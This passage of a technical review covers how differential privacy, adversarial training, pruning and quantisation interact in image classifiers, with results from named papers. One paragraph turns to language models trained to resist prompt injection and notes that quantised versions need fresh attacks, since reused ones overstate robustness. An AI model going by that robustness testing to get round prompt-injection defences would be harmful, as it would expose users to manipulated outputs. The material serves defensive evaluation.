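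Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and a privacy accountant adds up the total. Early accountants gave loose totals. Industry and academia have since adopted numerical ones with tighter estimates, according to *Beyond Membership* (2025). The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the result of every step, although most attackers see only the finished model. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) reports that realistic attacks on an MNIST model trained at ε = 2 revealed much less than the bound allows. The assumption is less pessimistic in a federation, where every hospital receives new weights in each round.

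The total privacy loss ε depends on the noise level σ, the sampling probability and the number of training steps. It does not depend on the learning rate, or on the clipping threshold C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Two models trained with different learning rates or clipping thresholds can therefore have the same ε and behave very differently under attack.

### Robustness after private training alone

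In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, using no adversarial training. The private network (ε below 5) had a clean accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary one. Under 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one, widening the gap from under 3 points to almost 20. The private network's decision boundaries were about 15% closer to the test images. It also handled common corruptions worse, with 27.0% accuracy on foggy digits, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network.

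To find the cause, they varied the noise and the clipping separately. More noise made the network less robust, and so did a smaller clipping bound with the noise held fixed. But a smaller bound also shrinks the gradients relative to the noise, so the second experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping.

Some of their private networks seemed more robust than ordinary ones. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger showed in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) that this extra robustness was probably an illusion. They trained two network designs on MNIST and added the boundary attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. The table shows how often this attack succeeded with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

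| Training | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 41.3% | 26.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |

The custom network with C = 10 and more noise (σ = 2) looked robust because PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps, but the boundary attack fooled it 98.3% of the time. Private networks had more zero gradients than ordinary ones, and the custom network's remaining gradients were up to 20 times as large. This is gradient masking, so anyone who tests a private model with PGD alone may overestimate its robustness.

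The four private rows in the table differ only in C, so they all have the same ε. The learning rate was also the same, so raising C from 1 to 10 made the noise in each weight update ten times as large. The custom network with C = 1 was almost as hard to fool as the ordinary one. The steep fall in robustness further down the table therefore comes from badly matched settings and was not necessary for this level of privacy.

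Boenisch and colleagues tested only evasion attacks. Their boundary attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on the ordinary custom network and 95.3% of the time on a private one with σ = 2 and C = 5. Cresswell mistakenly cites these figures as membership inference success rates. They support the claim that DP-SGD can make models less robust, but they are not evidence that it exposes training records.

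### How the learning rate changes robustness

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers had used the wrong settings. Starting with a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, they used DP-SGD to train only its last layer on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. With a learning rate of 1/64, clean accuracy was 89.5% and robust accuracy at 2/255 was 81.0%, compared with 79.6% for the most robust model trained without privacy. With a learning rate of 1/2, clean accuracy rose to 92.7% and robust accuracy fell to 27.0%. Someone who tuned the learning rate for clean accuracy would choose the second model and might blame privacy for its low robust accuracy.

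They explain the robustness of the first model with a linear example in which one class forms a tight cluster and the other is spread out. Clean accuracy is highest when the boundary lies close to the tight cluster, which leaves more room for the other class. But an attacker can then push much of the tight cluster across the boundary with a small change. In ordinary training, badly misclassified points from the spread-out class have large gradients that pull the boundary towards the tight cluster. Clipping limits these gradients, so the boundary settles further away.

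Bu and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a private classifier is more robust than the most accurate classifier if its boundary lies between the most accurate and the most robust positions. The proof covers a classifier that learns only the position of its boundary. They leave out the privacy noise when explaining how training reaches such a position, so any benefit in their explanation comes from clipping.

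The results for whole networks are less encouraging. Training every layer on CelebA gave 1.3% robust accuracy at 2/255 for a private ResNet-18 (ε = 2) and 1.2% for an ordinary one. The ordinary network had so little robustness that privacy could not visibly reduce it.

### The theory for two-layer networks

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses a simple network whose inputs have two parts, a useful feature and random noise. The key quantity is the ratio of the feature's size to that of the privacy noise. When this ratio is low, the network partly learns the noise, which is unrelated to the classes, and its weights grow. Larger weights let an attacker change the output more with the same change to the input.

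Their theorem says that an attack with budget r adds at most a constant times

r · d^(1−1/p) · [ TC/m + √(Td) · s/m + √d · s₀ ]

to their upper limit on the clean loss. Here T is the number of training steps, m the number of neurons per class, d the number of values in each part of the input, and p the distance measure. The standard deviation of the privacy noise is s, and that of the initial weights is s₀. The middle term comes from the privacy noise and grows with the square root of the number of steps. The first term grows faster and would still be there without noise.

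Xu and Chen conclude that privacy noise makes models easier to attack, but their theorem only shows that the upper limit on the loss rises with the noise, which does not prove that the loss itself rises. They also prove that a lower limit on the clean loss rises with the noise, but they do not prove this for the loss under attack. In their experiments with artificial data, the loss under attack rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. At ε = 3, their private CIFAR-10 network was 58% accurate on clean images and 3% accurate under attack at 4/255. A non-private network without adversarial training would probably do just as badly under attack, so the 3% figure does not isolate the effect of privacy.

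### Why the privacy accounting still works

Suppose the trainer now replaces every image in the batch with an attacked version. Let A(x, y, θ) be the attack, which takes one image, its label and the current weights. Before adding noise, the trainer computes

Σ clip( ∇_θ L(f_θ(A(x_i, y_i, θ)), y_i) ).

Removing one patient's record removes one vector of length at most C from this sum and leaves every other term unchanged. The privacy proof relies on no other property of the gradients, so it holds whether the vector came from the original X-ray or from a version altered by ten steps of PGD.

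The attack also uses the current weights, which earlier training on private data has shaped. But the privacy accounting already covers those weights and allows for an attacker who can see them, so using them again adds no privacy loss. The gradients inside the attack have no noise, but they are not visible outside the training process and affect the model only through the one clipped and noisy gradient. Private adversarial training therefore has the same ε as ordinary DP-SGD with the same noise, sampling and number of steps.

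Combining the two is slow. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes clipping as the slowest part of DP-SGD because most software does not give easy access to each record's gradient. The attack that generates the adversarial examples adds more passes through the network, but these need gradients only for the pixels and require no clipping.

### What breaks the accounting

Batch normalisation breaks the privacy guarantee by making records depend on each other, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns. It uses averages over the whole batch, so removing one record can change the gradients of all the others. Each gradient is clipped to a maximum length C, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size in their sum. Two gradients of length C can differ by up to 2C, so in a batch of 256, removing one record could in the worst case change the sum by C + 255 × 2C, or 511C.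 Trainers can avoid this by using normalisation that works within a single image.

An attack that uses other records causes the same problem, for example by pushing an X-ray towards the most similar X-ray of another patient or by computing a single change for the whole batch. Some remedies for memorisation also depend on other records. DeMem penalises the variance of the losses in a batch, so each record's contribution depends on how well the model fits the rest of the batch.

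Many versions of adversarial training use several variants of each image, such as a clean copy and an attacked one. If the trainer clips each variant's gradient to norm C separately, a record with K variants can change the sum by up to K × C, and the noise must be K times as large for the same protection. The trainer can avoid this by averaging the K gradients and then clipping the average. TRADES fits this scheme because its two terms add up to one loss per record. "Free" adversarial training needs more care because it reuses the same batch several times, whereas the usual privacy calculation assumes a new random batch at every step.

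Choices made outside the training loop can leak information too. Early stopping, for example, relies on held-out images, and if these come from patients, the privacy guarantee for the training records does not cover them. The same applies to a search for the best learning rate, which is hard to avoid, judging by Bu and Zhang's results.

### StoBatch and DP-Adv

Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, avoided the question of how to account for attacked images by adding noise to every image before training. Their method, StoBatch, also adds noise to the network's first hidden layer. It then builds adversarial examples from the noisy images, using the label the model predicts instead of the true one. Processing data that is already private causes no further privacy loss. The batches are fixed and do not overlap,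 so the privacy loss does not build up from step to step. The noise also lets the method certify some predictions against small changes.

The amount of noise is a problem. For an image with d pixels, a hidden layer of β neurons, a batch of m images and a privacy parameter ε₁, the noise on each pixel has scale d(β + 2)/(m · ε₁). With 784 pixels, 30 neurons, 2,500 images per batch and ε₁ = 1, the scale is about 10, but pixel values range only from −1 to 1.

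In 2021, Bu, Li and Zhao proposed DP-Adv, which replaces each training image with one adversarial example and then applies DP-SGD. They reported better accuracy and robustness than StoBatch. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, tested DP-Adv independently with a four-layer network. They set the privacy budget ε to 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and to 3 for CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.25, 0.15 and 8/255 respectively.

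| Data | DP-SGD, clean | Adversarial training, clean / robust | DP-Adv, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.1% / 94.6% | 94.7% / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% | 85.7% / 76.7% | 72.5% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 66.0% / 33.7% | 43.1% / 24.4% |

Adding privacy to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 9 to 30 points. Adding adversarial training to DP-SGD left clean accuracy unchanged on MNIST, but lowered it by more than nine points on Fashion-MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-10. The comparison omits robust accuracy for DP-SGD alone, so it does not show how much robustness adversarial training adds to a private model. Since DP-SGD can mask gradients, the robust figures for DP-Adv also need confirmation from an attack that does not use gradients.

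These averages may hide larger losses for some patients. Clipping reduces the influence of records with large gradients, which often come from under-represented groups, and adversarial training tends to protect rare classes less well. Both effects could make the model less reliable for patients with a rare disease.

On CIFAR-10, membership inference became steadily more accurate against the adversarially trained network, and after 100 epochs it was more accurate than against the undefended one. Against DP-Adv, its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that DP-Adv is as private in practice as DP-SGD. But they measured average accuracy with a single confidence threshold, which can miss badly exposed records. The guarantee is also loose at ε = 3, where it allows an attacker to be right up to about 95% of the time on equal numbers of members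 and non-members. A test with planted records would better measure how close adversarial training brings the actual leakage to that limit.

### Is DP-Adv's guarantee incomplete?

Thakkar and colleagues write that DP-Adv "lacks formal privacy guarantees", and anonymous conference reviewers had raised similar doubts in 2022. One concern is that DP-Adv makes its adversarial examples with an ordinary, non-private optimiser. Another is that training produces many different adversarial examples from each image, which together might reveal more about the image than any single one. Thakkar and colleagues also suggest that the standard definition of differential privacy may not fit a training set that changes every epoch.

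None of this exposes a gap in the algorithm they describe. It builds each adversarial example from one record and the current weights and clips one gradient per record, so using a non-private optimiser to build the examples adds no privacy loss. Ordinary DP-SGD also uses each record many times, and its privacy accounting includes every use. The rule for adding up these losses allows the calculation at each step to depend on earlier results, so the image can change between steps.

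Part of the confusion may arise because Thakkar and colleagues justify DP-Adv's privacy with the rule about processing private data that StoBatch relies on. But StoBatch attacks images that already contain noise, whereas DP-Adv attacks the original images, so DP-Adv's guarantee has to come from the bound on each record's contribution.

To test the second concern, Thakkar and colleagues ran membership inference separately on each CIFAR-10 class and found accuracies between about 50% and 52%. This provides little evidence about that concern, which was about many versions of one image, because each class contains thousands of different images.

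The privacy guarantee is weaker for a patient who contributes several X-rays. Leaving δ aside, the ε for a group of k records can be k times as large, so at ε = 1.7 per X-ray, a patient with five X-rays in the training set is protected only at ε = 8.5. This weakness affects DP-SGD with or without adversarial training, and the remedy is to clip each patient's combined contribution.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

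Pre-training on public data reduces the accuracy lost to privacy, since private training only has to adapt a model that already recognises useful features. Bu and Zhang also combined DP-SGD with adversarial training on their pre-trained network. They again trained only the last layer, using attacks of up to 2/255, and then tested the network against larger attacks.

| Training of the last layer | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
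|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for clean accuracy | 2 | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 2 | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private and adversarial | 2 | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Private and adversarial | 8 | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | none | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial only | none | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

Without adversarial training, the private model tuned for robustness beat the ordinary one at both budgets. With adversarial training, privacy at ε = 2 lowered clean accuracy by three points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 13 points. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered only about four of those 13 points. In a separate test with ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 0.5, adversarial training lowered the robust accuracy of a private model with ε = 2 from 72.0% to 70.5%.

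The clean accuracy is about twice what Thakkar and colleagues obtained without pre-training. The robust figures are harder to believe, because the non-private model's 67.0% is close to the RobustBench record of 73.7% even though the adversarial training changed only one layer on top of ordinary features. Bu and Zhang compared only gradient-based attacks, so these results need checking with a gradient-free attack on the pixels.

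Pre-training also helps less when the public data differ from the private data. Xu and Chen pre-trained a ResNet-18 on upright CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Clean accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A small network reached 49% at the largest angle, better than the ResNet. Chest X-rays differ from ordinary photographs in more than angle, so a hospital should not expect the CIFAR-10 results to carry over.

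### Proved and observed costs

In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) studied how fast training converges for a linear classifier. In their formulas, privacy adds terms that grow with the number of inputs and the amount of noise, while adversarial training adds terms that grow with the perturbation budget. The two effects are almost independent, and the only term they share slightly reduces the total. But the formulas are upper limits that Hayes and colleagues do not claim are tight, so they do not prove that either effect is unavoidable.

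In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a private MNIST network at ε = 3.8 from 96.1% to 94.4%. Without privacy, it raised clean accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2%. Adversarial training also improved robust accuracy less in private models than in ordinary ones, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. These results, like those of Thakkar and colleagues, come from particular networks and settings.

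Requiring a model to be both robust and private can increase the amount of data it needs. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* for linear classifiers with d inputs, where every point is at least γ from the correct boundary. A learner needs roughly 1/γ² records to be only robust or only private, but roughly d records to be both with δ = 0. For an X-ray with 50,176 pixels and γ = 0.1, that is about 100 records compared with about 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

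The proof uses the fact that a space with many dimensions contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. For each direction, Ghazi and colleagues build a small classification problem whose boundary must face that direction. No single classifier can solve two of these problems robustly, because points with opposite labels lie too close together. The learner therefore has to pick one answer from exponentially many, but privacy limits how much any single record can influence the choice, so the learner needs many records.

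DP-SGD uses a δ above zero, which lowers the requirement to roughly √d/γ, or about 2,200 records in the same example. Ghazi and colleagues prove this minimum only for learners that must output a linear classifier. If the learner may output another kind of model, such as a neural network, the best minimum they prove is again about 1/γ². This theory therefore leaves open whether private and robust neural networks necessarily need more data. They also give an algorithm that achieves both privacy and robustness with close to the minimum number of records, so the two goals are compatible even for linear classifiers when there is enough data.

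## What happens when an adversarially trained model is pruned or quantised?

Pruning and quantisation usually make an adversarially trained model less robust, often before its clean accuracy falls noticeably. The loss depends on how far the developer compresses the model and whether adversarial training continues during or after compression. Removing 99% of an image classifier's weights lowered its robust accuracy by about four points with the best pruning method tested so far, and by 20 points with others.

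Compression conflicts with adversarial training because it makes networks smaller, while adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training does. Adversarially trained networks also have fewer weights near zero, so developers can remove fewer weights without harm.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

A hospital that needs a small robust model could prune a larger one or train a small one from the start. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared these options. On MNIST, their smallest network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3, its clean and robust accuracy both stayed at 11.35%. That is the share of ones among the test digits, so the network was evidently labelling every image as a one. They tried seven ways of setting the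 initial weights and three training algorithms, and almost every run failed.

They then pruned a network four times as wide down to the same size, and it had a clean accuracy of 96.22% and a robust accuracy of 89.41%. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so pruning had removed about fifteen-sixteenths of them. The smallest network can therefore hold a robust classifier, but adversarial training from scratch rarely produces one.

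One method combines adversarial training and pruning in a single objective. The trainer minimises the usual adversarial training loss, but allows each layer i at most n_i non-zero filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image.

Gradient descent cannot handle this limit directly, because a filter is either in or out. Ye and colleagues therefore keep a second, sparse copy of the weights, z, and a running record, u, of how far the two copies differ. They repeat three steps:

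1. Train θ on PGD examples, with an added penalty of (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ sets the penalty's strength.
2. Make a new z from θ + u by keeping the n_i largest filters in each layer and setting the others to zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.9 and 0.4, and may keep only one. The sparse copy z becomes (0.9, 0), and u records the difference of 0.4. In the next round, the penalty pulls the second weight towards −0.4 instead of 0, which makes the pull stronger. If the network's resistance to attacks depends on that weight, the adversarial loss opposes this pull. The weight may then outgrow the other one and replace it in z.

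On CIFAR-10, pruning had a much smaller advantage. The table compares small ResNets trained from scratch with ones pruned from a width-16 network, which had a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a robust accuracy of 49.3%.

| Final width | From scratch, clean / robust | Pruned from width 16, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% |
| 4 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% |
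| 8 | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% |

Robust accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Training that gets stuck therefore explains most of the dramatic MNIST result, and a developer whose small network trains normally should expect less from pruning.

Another possible explanation for the success of pruning is the lottery ticket hypothesis, a conjecture about ordinary training. It holds that a large network contains a small one with lucky initial weights, which would perform just as well if trained alone. Ye and colleagues gave their two smallest MNIST networks initial weights inherited from larger ones, but six of the seven attempts failed. Other researchers have had more success with this approach, possibly because they removed individual weights step by step, whereas Ye and colleagues removed whole filters.

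An attacker who has only the full-size model can attack its pruned version almost as well as one who has the pruned model. Adversarial examples made on the width-4 MNIST network reduced the accuracy of its pruned version to 91.4%, while examples made directly on the pruned network reduced it to 89.4%.

### Pruning before, during and after training

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods that try to keep a pruned network robust. Fifteen of them prune after training, usually by removing weights from an adversarially trained network and fine-tuning the rest on adversarial examples. HYDRA (Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) gives every weight an importance score, adjusts the scores by adversarial training, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. This can keep a small weight that matters for robustness.

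Six methods prune before the main training run. They train the full network briefly to find a promising smaller network, then train the smaller network from the beginning. The remaining five prune during training and can restore weights they removed earlier. FlyingBird, for example, removes the smallest weights and restores those where the loss has the steepest gradient.

The original papers used different networks and attacks, and only nine of the 26 used AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues therefore retrained and re-tested the ten methods for which they had working code, producing 168 pruned models. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with individual weights pruned and an attack budget of 8/255. It omits two methods whose published results Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. RADMM is Ye and colleagues' method, which the survey classes as pruning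 after training because it starts from a robust network.

| Method | When it prunes | Full network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | After | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | After | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | After | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | After | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| RobustBird | Before | – | 43.4% | 44.6% | 37.1% |
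| Li20 | Before | – | 41.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% |
| FlyingBird | During | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| TwinRep | During | – | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |

Under the stronger test, a network could still lose 90% of its weights and stay fairly robust. When 99% were removed, only HARP and FlyingBird kept robust accuracy above 40%, and they did so with a second network design too. HARP prunes after training and FlyingBird prunes during it, so the timing of pruning does not seem to determine the outcome.

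Both methods search for the best share of weights to remove from each layer. Suppose a network has one layer of 10,000 weights and another of a million. Removing 99% from each leaves only 100 weights in the small layer, which may be too few to pass on the information the next layer uses. A method that sets each layer's share separately might keep the same total number of weights, but with 5,000 in the small layer and 5,100 in the large one.

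Being able to prune some layers more than others may matter more than having a clever rule for choosing individual weights. Piras and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which removes the smallest weights. With 99% of the weights removed, robust accuracy was 30.0% when they took the same share from every layer and 37.0% when they used LAMP, a formula that takes little compute, to set each layer's share. The second result was about the same as for RADMM and RobustBird and higher than for TwinRep.

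PwoA's robust accuracy also fell steeply, to 29.0% at 99% pruning. It still classified 76.3% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy was a poor indicator of the lost robustness. In fine-tuning, PwoA's pruned network learns to imitate the full robust network, whereas most of the other methods train on adversarial examples. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result fits earlier studies, in which most networks were more robust when researchers retrained them after pruning.

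Piras and colleagues' AutoAttack results were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the original papers' PGD figures where the two could be compared. The published figure for unpruned TRADES also fell, by 3.5 points, under AutoAttack, so the gap does not show that pruned models are especially overrated. The comparison is also rough because they had to recreate the models and sometimes pruned a different share of the weights.

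The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. A hospital that expects an attacker to make only small perturbations might therefore choose a different method from the top-ranked one in the table.

All these results are for removing individual weights, which leaves a network of the same shape with many zeros in it, so it runs little faster on ordinary hardware. Removing whole filters makes the network smaller, but usually reduces robustness more. When filter removal eliminated 90% of the weights, robust accuracy on the same task was 44.3% for TwinRep, 41.6% for HARP, 37.3% for RADMM and 28.6% for PwoA. Only TwinRep did better this way than with individual weights removed.

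### Why a compressible network can be fragile

Capacity may not be the only problem. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that the structure that makes a network easy to compress also helps an attacker.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, measures the matrix's overall size.

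A four-by-four matrix with singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm, 2, as one with singular values of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The second is easier to compress because 8 numbers describe it completely, whereas the first generally needs all 16. Both matrices typically turn random noise of length 0.1 into an output of about the same length. But an attacker can align a perturbation of length 0.1 with the second matrix's one sensitive direction, which doubles its length to 0.2.

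In a deep network, this stretching can build up from layer to layer. Ten layers like the second matrix could stretch a perturbation by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, if each layer's output pointed in the sensitive direction of the next. Real layers rarely align this closely, and the theory includes a correction for this.

For a single matrix W with h rows and columns, the theory gives an upper limit on the largest stretch:

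largest stretch ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · (Frobenius norm of W).

Here k is the number of dominant singular values, s is the share of the singular values' total contributed by the rest, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are. For the first matrix above, k = 4 and s = β = 0, so the limit is (2/4) × 2 = 1, which matches the true value. For the second, k = 1 and the limit is 4, twice the true value. The formula allows more stretching when there are fewer dominant directions, but the real effect can be smaller.

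A similar limit applies to networks in which a few neurons dominate, which suits the removal of whole neurons or filters. This limit depends on the largest sum of absolute weights in any neuron. The same kind of sum determined how much an ℓ∞ attacker could lower the margin in the linear example of adversarial training.

Barsbey and colleagues tested whether attacks find these directions by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that concentrated its singular values. In one example, PGD converged on a dominant direction by its sixth step, while a black-box attack took about 200 steps. They also fine-tuned a pre-trained Swin Transformer on SVHN with increasing pressure to concentrate its weights in a few neurons. Robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%.

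Adversarial training made a ResNet-18 more robust overall, but robustness still fell as the network became more compressible, much as it had with ordinary training.

The sensitive directions come from training that concentrates the weights, and they remain in the pruned network. Pruning itself does not create them, because setting a matrix's small singular values to zero leaves its largest one unchanged. A developer therefore has to choose between higher accuracy before pruning and a smaller loss of accuracy after heavy pruning. Barsbey and colleagues tested this with two adversarially trained networks, one of which they had also trained to be compressible. The compressible network never matched the other's unpruned accuracy, clean or robust, but it lost considerably less accuracy when they removed many filters.

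As more filters were pruned, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even after adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is still worth doing, because earlier studies consistently found that retraining helped, but it does not restore all the robustness lost in pruning.

Barsbey and colleagues improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning by combining two changes. They limited how much of each layer's total filter size could be removed, instead of removing the same share of filters from every layer, and they kept the largest filters closer to one another in size during training. HARP, the strongest method in the benchmark, kept the layers' stretching lower than a simpler pruning method did, although it was not designed to do so.

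### How rounding affects an attack

Quantising the weights rounds them once, before anyone uses the model, and changes the model slightly for all inputs. Many systems also round the activations passed between layers. This rounding happens again for every image, so it acts directly on an attacker's perturbation.

Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest multiple of 0.25. If an attack moves an activation from 0.30 to 0.35, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. If it moves another from 0.36 to 0.39, the rounded value goes from 0.25 to 0.50, so a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.25. When a few perturbations grow this way in an early layer, the next layer receives a larger disturbance, which pushes more activations across a rounding threshold.

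Lin and colleagues found in 2019 that conventional quantisation made networks less robust, according to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, a review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023). Lin and colleagues proposed defensive quantisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify changes in its input. Perturbations then tend to stay small enough for rounding to remove them. The resulting networks were more robust than the full-precision versions and more accurate on clean images.

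Rounding the weights cannot absorb a perturbation in this way, but it can reduce the margin that protects an image. The error in each weight is at most half a rounding step. With 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, a step is about 0.008, so the largest error is about 0.004. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size 1, errors in the same direction would add up to almost 4. Errors in random directions mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 0.07. Under attack, a robust model classifies many images correctly by only a small margin, so even a small shift can make it misclassify some of them.

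Quantisation also makes robustness harder to measure, because rounding activations masks gradients just as rounding pixel values does. A tester can avoid this problem by using the smooth substitute that Athalye and colleagues used. Making adversarial examples on the full-precision model and trying them on the quantised one also helps, because the two models are usually very similar.

Rakin and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarially trained networks became more robust when they stored activations with only one to three bits, which allows two to eight different values. They used black-box attacks as well as PGD, so gradient masking probably does not explain the whole gain. But they ran their tests two years before AutoAttack came out, and Pavlitska and colleagues found only a handful of papers on quantisation and robustness. There is therefore little evidence that quantisation makes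 robust models more robust.

Some developers have also compressed language models, storing each weight in three or four bits or removing more than half of the weights, with almost no loss on ordinary measures of performance. Those measures would not detect a loss of robustness, and in image classifiers robustness tends to fall before ordinary performance does. A developer who quantises a model trained to resist prompt injection should attack the quantised version again, preferably with attacks adapted to it. Experience with Gemini 2.5 suggests that reusing old attacks would overstate the model's robustness.

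### Training with compression in mind

Developers can also prepare a network for compression from the start of training. Gui and colleagues did this in 2019 with ATMC, which combines adversarial training, pruning and quantisation in one procedure. They compared it with other methods, including adversarially training a network, pruning it, and then adversarially training it again. They found a trade-off between robustness, clean accuracy and compression, and ATMC achieved a better balance than naive compression.

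Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, apply the idea to certified robustness. Their method, CACTUS, trains the full network and compressed versions of it together. For each version, it computes

λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · (certified loss),

and then adjusts the shared weights to lower the average. The certified loss comes from a calculation like the one in CROWN-IBP. Xu and Singh apply it only to small regions around adversarial examples, which makes the trained network more accurate but proves nothing by itself. They obtain the actual proofs after training.

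For pruning, each training step uses the full network and a copy with 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights removed, and selects those weights afresh. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation, training uses adversarial weight perturbation instead, which also reduced membership leakage in tests by Li and colleagues. An attack changes each weight by up to η in whichever direction raises the loss most. If no rounding error exceeds η, the attack could produce the rounded network, so that network's loss cannot exceed the worst case for changes of that size. In practice the attack only approximates the worst case, so the trained network has no guarantee against rounding until someone certifies the rounded version.

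Xu and Singh used CIFAR-10 to compare CACTUS with SABR, a leading certified training method that doesn't account for compression, and QA-IBP, which is designed for 8-bit networks. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of images proven to be classified correctly under any perturbation of up to 8/255.

| Training | Full precision, clean / certified | 8-bit, clean / certified |
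|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 42.2% / 1.1% |
| QA-IBP | 36.8% / 22.5% | 32.6% / 20.8% |
| CACTUS | 51.3% / 32.7% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

SABR lost almost all its certified robustness when quantised, but this may overstate the danger of rounding. Its certified accuracy also fell to 12.1% with 16-bit floating-point numbers, even though rounding to that format typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Errors that small should hardly affect a network, so something else in the procedure may have contributed. The pruning results are easier to believe. When Xu and Singh pruned 70% of the network by removing whole structures, SABR's certified accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.4%, and CACTUS's from 34.8% to 30.4%.

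They also trained one network for both kinds of compression. The figures are certified accuracies on the same task:

| Trained for | Uncompressed | 70% pruned | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 34.8% | 32.5% | 21.6% |
| Quantisation | 32.7% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Both | 31.9% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Training a network for one kind of compression only partly protected it against the other. The network trained for both came within about a point of the network trained specifically for each kind, but performed slightly worse before compression. Xu and Singh do not report results for a network that is both pruned and quantised, which a developer short of memory would probably want. Their networks were also small, with seven layers.

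### Compressing the training data

Adversarial training is slow, so a trainer might prefer to shrink the data set instead of the model. Dataset condensation replaces the training images with a much smaller set of synthetic ones, meant to produce a similarly accurate model. Chen and Selvan (2024), in *Is Adversarial Training with Compressed Datasets Effective?*, found that adversarial training on a condensed set does not produce similar robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 36.2% with the full data and 12.6% with a condensed set. A random selection of real images of the same size gave 28.3%, though with large differences between runs. Making the condensed set eight times as large raised robust accuracy only to 13.0%.

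Dataset condensation preserves what a model needs for clean accuracy, which can include the fragile clues that an attacker reverses. Chen and Selvan therefore tried choosing real images so that every original image lies within a distance η of a chosen one with the same label. A training attack with a budget of r + η around the chosen images then also covers the ball of radius r around every original. The trainer weights each chosen image by how many originals it represents. The loss on the small set is then an upper bound on the adversarial loss for the full set, if the larger balls of different classes do not overlap.

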